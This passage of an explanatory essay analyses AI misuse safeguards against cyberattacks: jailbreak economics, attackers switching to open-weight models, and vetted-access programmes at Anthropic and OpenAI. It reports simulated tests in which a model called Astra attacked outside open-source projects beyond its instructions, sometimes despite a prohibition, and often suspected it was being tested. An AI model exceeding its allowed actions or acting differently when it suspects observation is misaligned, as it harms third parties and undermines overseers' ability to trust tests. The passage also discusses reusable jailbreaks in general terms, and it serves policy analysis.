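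Some attacks succeed only if the attacker gets past a model's safeguards many times. OpenAI expects that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated help with different steps, so it worries less about any single answer that gets past its filters. If an attacker needs 20 pieces of help and has an independent 90% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting them all is about 12%. A jailbreak that works on many kinds of request removes much of this protection. If its inventor shares it, a filter that used to stop most attackers may soon stop very few. OpenAI therefore gives priority to finding reusable jailbreaks.

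### When attackers switch models

A filter reduces attacks in proportion to the requests it blocks only if blocked users give up. Many can instead switch to another model, such as the cheap DeepSeek models popular with Artex users.

Suppose a company blocks 90% of the attackers who use its model, and 80% of those blocked switch to open-weight models that are 70% as effective. Total harm then falls by about 40%, not 90%. If every blocked attacker switched to an equally good model, harm would not fall at all.

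For the hardest attacks, attackers may have no equally good model to switch to until open-weight models catch up, which has recently taken 4 to 7 months. So in practice, filters on the best closed models may do more to delay the hardest attacks than to reduce the number of ordinary ones, even though the arithmetic of repeated attempts suggests the opposite. The value of that delay depends on how much defenders do in that time.

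### Measures taken in 2026

| Measure | What it limits most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans, request filters and usage limits | Casual misuse of hosted models | Attackers can open new accounts or switch models |
| Patching and basic security | Ordinary attacks, whichever model the attacker uses | Many organisations are slow, and zero-days have no fix yet |
| Delayed or restricted release | Attacks that only the best models can carry out | Comparable open-weight models may follow within months |
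| Vetted access | Misuse of the most dangerous functions | Attackers may steal or misuse an approved account |
| Early access for defenders | Ordinary and advanced attacks, if defenders fix what they find | Small organisations may lack the staff to use it |

Besides banning accounts, Anthropic now blocks some requests to its most capable models in real time, such as those for ransomware or mass data theft, as Guru and colleagues describe. Tasks that could serve either attack or defence go through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals continue their work. Under Project Glasswing, the company studies the offensive abilities of its most capable model before making it widely available.

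OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the public version can review and patch code but refuses requests such as creating a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is usable. OpenAI also restricts large-scale automated vulnerability searches by people outside its vetted programme. The safeguards therefore limit how many programs one user can search, as well as how difficult a task the model will help with.

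Vetted defenders can get more help through a service called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, it raised the share of proof-of-concept requests that Astra completed from 2.4% to 92%. Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of the tasks in a wider test of advanced cyber requests, so approval does not give users everything the model can do. But the extra access makes an approved account much more valuable to steal than an ordinary one. OpenAI counts compromised accounts and use beyond the approved purpose among its main risks.

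Vetting also does not stop an agent from exceeding a legitimate user's instructions. Gooding describes simulated tests in which AISI gave Astra difficult security challenges and apparent internet access. Astra targeted outside open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited its use. It often suspected it was in a simulation, so these rates may not match its behaviour in real work.

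Restrictions also hinder defenders, who need many of the same techniques as attackers. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, including for people doing legitimate security work. A small water company may also find it harder than a large bank to get approval, although it probably needs the help more.

OpenAI's $1 billion subsidy for defenders could help with this. Gooding reports that it will initially favour American utilities, state and local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers with few security resources. These groups include many of the weakly defended organisations most exposed to a rise in ordinary attacks. Fixes to open-source software can also protect everyone who installs them, whichever model an attacker uses. OpenAI wants defenders to use up the subsidy within six months, about as long as open-weight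 models have recently taken to catch up.
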